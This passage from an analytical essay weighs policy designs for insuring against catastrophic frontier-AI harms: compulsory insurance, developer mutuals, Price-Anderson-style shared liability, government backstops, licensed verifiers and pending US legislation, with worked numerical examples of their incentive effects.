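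Still, $2 billion is small next to the disasters Trout considers. In the table, it raises the amount at stake for the developer and its insurer from $40 billion to $42 billion, so even a perfectly calculated premium would add little to the developer's existing incentive. The mandate would have to work mainly by making outsiders examine risks that overconfident managers ignore and letting them refuse cover until the managers act.

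In AI Frontiers, Gabriel Weil, who proposed punitive damages for near misses, makes a different case for compulsory insurance. His version would cover losses that private insurers can pay. The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent, and insurers would judge the models. They could base premiums on the computing power used in training, test results and how widely people use a model. They would reassess a developer when it started a major training run or released a model for anyone to download. They would charge more for models that are hard to evaluate, which would reward openness.

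Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, because a large enough disaster would bankrupt the insurer too. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums miss. The government would need more expertise than Weil suggests, because it would have to know roughly how much damage a model could do to set a sensible minimum level of cover.

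A mandate can also give insurers great power. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance. When the United States and its allies cut off that insurance for Iranian oil in 2012, Iran's exports plummeted, as CSIS recounts. A developer that couldn't get compulsory insurance would also have to stop. Weil thinks the system is working if a developer has to slow down because its practices make insurance unaffordable. Trout warns that stopping AI development because nobody sells the insurance would be a pyrrhic victory. They can both be right, because a high premium can reflect a developer's own dangerous practices, but if nobody sells the insurance, careful developers have to stop along with careless ones.

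### Insurance owned by the developers

If nobody will sell $2 billion of cover, developers could supply it themselves through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Nuclear operators formed one after Three Mile Island. Shipowners have run mutuals for about 170 years, which now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual that would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool safety research. Dattani, Trout and Kvist, who all work at AIUC, argue that courts are too slow to manage frontier AI, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without experts investigating what went wrong.

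A mutual could pay for research that no single developer would fund. In the earlier example, $100 million of research would save each of five developers $30 million, so all five would gain if they split the cost equally.

However, a mutual creates moral hazard. Suppose one of five members causes a $15 billion accident. Without insurance, it would pay the whole bill. If the mutual splits the bill equally, the member pays $3 billion and its rivals pay $12 billion. The member has less reason to be careful, so the mutual makes the public safer only if the rivals' inspections more than make up for that. The mutual could reduce the moral hazard by charging riskier members more, or by making the member at fault pay the first few billion dollars itself.

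AI developers may find it hard to inspect each other, because they compete for the same customers and won't want a rival's engineers studying an unreleased model. When American nuclear operators formed their mutual, most served separate regions and had few secrets to protect from one another. An AI mutual could employ its own inspectors, and Trout suggests that developers lend it engineers, as nuclear operators have done. The members might also all underestimate the same danger, and then none would press for stricter rules.

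Funding the mutual is another difficulty. Trout and colleagues want ordinary insurers and reinsurers to take part but don't expect them to supply most of the capital, so the members would have to. A major AI disaster could reduce the value of all five member companies just as the mutual asked them to pay.

Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual by warning that, if they failed to agree, the government could make insurers offer the cover together through a joint underwriting association. American Nuclear Insurers began in a similar way. Trout expects an association to spend less on prevention than a mutual and to charge more, because a mutual returns its surplus to its members.

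Competition law might not be a serious obstacle to the mutual, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act protects insurers from much federal antitrust law. Trout notes that this protection doesn't cover boycotts, so the mutual couldn't exclude a developer arbitrarily, but it would sometimes need to refuse a dangerous one. If the law required developers to have the mutual's insurance, a refusal would shut that developer down, and the developer would probably claim in court that its rivals had arranged it.

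### Sharing the bill after a disaster

Under shared residual liability, the developer at fault pays everything it can, and the other developers pay the rest. In the table, each rival pays $15 billion. Weil argues that this would give every developer a stake in how careful its rivals are. But the rivals couldn't do much about a careless developer unless they also had a right to inspect it. Without a mutual insurer or binding standards, shared liability would mostly compensate victims. It would also leave $100 billion of a $300 billion disaster unpaid, because the five developers together could pay only $200 billion.

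The best-known law of this kind is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because insurers wouldn't cover nuclear power on their own. It has three layers:

1. Insurers pay the first $500 million or so of the damage to the public.
2. The owners of all American reactors share the next layer. They pay nothing towards it unless an accident happens.
3. The government stands behind both. The Act doesn't set aside a fixed sum, so Congress would have to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

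Since an inflation adjustment in 2023, owners can owe up to about $158 million per reactor for each accident. With some 95 reactors, the industry's layer comes to about $15 billion, so Trout and colleagues' figure of about $13 billion looks out of date.

The Act caps the industry's liability at the total of the insurers' and owners' layers, about $15.5 billion. A safety measure that halved a reactor's one in 10,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion accident would be worth $5 million a year to society, but it would save the insurers and reactor owners together $775,000. That reactor's owner would save only about $8,000 through its share of the owners' layer, because every owner pays the same $158 million per reactor.

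A nuclear operator has reasons besides liability to be careful. A meltdown would destroy a reactor worth billions of dollars, and federal inspectors can close a badly run plant. An AI developer might not lose its main asset in a catastrophe. If a criminal used its model to plan a biological attack, the model would still work afterward. A liability cap could therefore weaken incentives for safety more in AI than it has in nuclear power.

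Trout defends a cap if it is high enough, because the precautions that prevent a $100 billion accident are probably much the same as those that prevent a $1 trillion one. That is a reasonable argument for a very high cap, but it doesn't justify the $20 billion cap in the table, which cuts the loss to the developer at fault from $40 billion to $4 billion. A law could instead cap what the other developers owe and leave the one at fault liable for everything it has.

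Trout and colleagues also suggest concentrating liability, as nuclear law does. If victims of an AI disaster had to claim against one designated company, insurers wouldn't need to set aside separate capital for every supplier that might also be sued. The designated company could still try to recover money from a supplier at fault.

### What a government backstop does to incentives

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers about $32.5 billion. Insurers then cut back terrorism cover so sharply that some construction projects stopped, because lenders required it. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shares the cost of large attacks. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it created moral hazard. By contrast, the Price-Anderson Act charged nuclear operators fees and made the government a modest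 profit.

Supporters of a backstop answer the subsidy objection by saying that developers already have an implicit backstop for free. A government can't credibly promise to leave disaster victims without help, so developers may already be counting on a rescue. An explicit backstop would let the government demand fees, better security and more disclosure in return.

A government fee for covering losses above an industry pool would reward safety only if it depended on each developer's risk. Suppose the government agreed to cover $100 billion of these losses, with a one in 1,000 chance each year of having to pay the full amount. A fair total fee would be $100 million a year. If the government charged nothing, it would give the developers a subsidy of that amount. If it charged each of five developers $20 million, the subsidy would disappear, but no developer would pay less by becoming safer.

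The government would find catastrophic AI risk as hard to estimate as insurers do, though it has some information that they lack. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could share summary scores from classified tests of whether models help people make weapons or attack computer systems.

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) also proposes three layers of cover for AI: compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool, and federal reinsurance for the rarest disasters. Its pool would pay for recurring losses that aren't catastrophic, whereas the nuclear pool pays only after a major accident. Insurers can most easily set a separate price for each developer when losses recur, so pooling these losses would weaken incentives for safety unless the pool charged developers with bad records more.

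Any backstop needs a clear definition of the disasters it covers. CSIS cites the drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers after the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017. The insurers argued that the attack counted as an act of war, and the dispute lasted until January 2024. CSIS wants Congress to specify in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and which official decides.

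### Paying before or after a disaster

Compulsory policies and mutuals collect premiums before anything goes wrong, so they can pay for inspections and research. Under shared liability and the nuclear industry's layer of cover, companies pay only after an accident. This might encourage them to spend more on safety, but it raises no money in advance for inspections or research.

Collecting money early doesn't by itself reward safety. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, so a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one. The fund makes sure victims get paid, but Trout expects such funds to create the worst moral hazard of any design and thinks they make sense only alongside strict regulation. An AI compensation fund that charged developers a flat share of their revenue would have the same weakness.

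### Licensed verifiers

In September 2026 CSIS proposed that the government build a database of AI incidents, bring state insurance regulators together to review AI exclusions, prepare a layered federal backstop, and license independent verification organisations to check AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, funded the work.

The incident database could help with near misses, such as the $5 million transfer that a clerk happened to stop. CSIS would copy an American aviation scheme that removes names from reports and gives the people who file them some protection from punishment. Pilots and air traffic controllers send that scheme tens of thousands of reports a year. CSIS would make reporting compulsory for severe AI incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

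CSIS would prepare the backstop now but start it only once there is enough data to design it well. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because a market will develop as it did for cyber insurance. CSIS replies that in that case the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. But developers and their investors might take more risks once they knew the backstop was there.

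Under the verification proposal, the state decides which harms companies must prevent, and licensed private organisations work out how to test for them. Connecticut has gone furthest, with a law signed on 2 June 2026 that lets the state license up to five verifiers in a pilot from July 2027. Companies can choose whether to take part, and a certificate will count as evidence in their favour in court.

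Other states have considered much stronger legal protection, known as a safe harbour. Ohio's House Bill 628, still in committee in early August, would require courts to presume that a company wasn't liable for the kinds of harm its certificate covered. Victims could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as misleading the verifier. California's SB 813 would also have protected certified developers from lawsuits, but Weil reported in July that the bill had failed.

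Strong liability protection can discourage safety work that the certificate doesn't require. Suppose an additional safeguard costs $5 million a year and prevents $20 million of harm. If victims win 60% of their claims, the safeguard saves the developer $12 million. If a certificate cuts that share to 40%, as a Connecticut one might, the safeguard saves $8 million and is still worth buying. But if protection like Ohio's cut the share to 5%, the safeguard would save only $1 million, less than it costs, and the developer's insurer would also have little reason to encourage it.

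Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their verifiers. CSIS answers that verifiers would need a public licence, and that the Connecticut and Ohio bills bar verifiers' staff from working for the companies they check or owning shares in them. These rules remove some conflicts of interest, but verifiers would still want repeat business. Weil adds that a government able to catch lenient verifiers would need much of the expertise it was trying to outsource. CSIS's better argument is that insurers would use the certificates while risking their own money. This argument applies only to companies that buy insurance, and a voluntary certificate doesn't make them buy it.

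### Bills in Congress and Amodei's five principles

The FRONTIER Act would bring licensed verifiers to the federal level. It grew out of a bipartisan draft released in June 2026. That draft would require developers with revenue above $500 million that build cutting-edge models to hire a verifier within a year and every six months after that, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. It would also override, for three years, state laws on developing AI models.

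The FRONTIER Act, as Weil describes it, requires audits but not insurance. He says Congress could add compulsory insurance with a single amendment. Illinois and New York already require frontier developers to get outside audits, though neither state licenses the auditors or gives the results any legal effect.

Anthropic also had its own draft bill, which leaked in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz wasn't sure it would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

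In November, Anthropic's chief executive set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and controls on the overall pace of frontier AI. Neither liability nor insurance is among them. All five would apply before anyone was hurt, so they could address disasters too large for damages to deter. Embedded evaluators could also help insurers, because they have access much like an employee's and could see far more than an underwriter who sends a questionnaire.

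Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had largely stalled by 30 November. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and may push a bill through, although the White House could resist. Bills that haven't passed by then will lapse, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it.

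### Objections to relying on insurers

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can tell which AI companies are riskier. Weil replies that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to offer cover, and that insurers covered satellites and reactors before either had a record of losses. Trout finds that insurers do fairly well with dangers they know about, even very uncertain ones, and badly with those they haven't thought of. Life insurers coped with pandemics, for example, but the September 11 attacks surprised property insurers. Trout would therefore require AI insurers to search regularly for new threats.

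These replies make a good case that insurers could set a price for the whole industry, but they don't show that insurers would charge careful developers less than careless ones. Trout responds that insurers could still require particular safeguards, as cyber insurers did with login security. Such requirements should help protect against known attacks, but nobody yet knows which safeguards would reliably prevent a loss of control.

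A narrow mandate would probably leave one insurer with a monopoly. Trout sees an advantage in this. An insurer with competitors might pay to make a client safer and then lose that client to a rival with a lower premium. A monopoly insurer keeps the benefit, and Trout cites evidence that monopolies invest more in preventing losses.

But a monopoly could also hold safety back. Under negligence, courts often compare a company's precautions with what is normal in its industry. If an insurer that covered every developer helped one of them invent a better safeguard, courts might start to expect it from the rest, and the insurer would face more claims. Trout acknowledges this problem and favours strict liability, under which the industry norm wouldn't matter. A mutual might cause another problem, because the established developers that owned it would set the terms on which a new competitor could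 get insurance.

Insurers might also lobby for laws that make it harder for victims to sue. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby too, that courts tend to award more against insured defendants, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. But this evidence is about ordinary insurers. A mutual would belong to the AI developers, who would gain directly from weaker liability and could lobby for it through the mutual.

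Finally, governments might neglect regulation if insurers seemed to be doing it for them. CSIS points out that insurers don't answer to voters and don't have to consider harm beyond their own losses. Trout calls the concern well founded but notes that insurers have sometimes helped regulators, for example by lobbying governments to require airbags. He also expects the threat of government action to keep private standards high. That threat would be credible only if the government kept enough experts to notice when those standards were too low.
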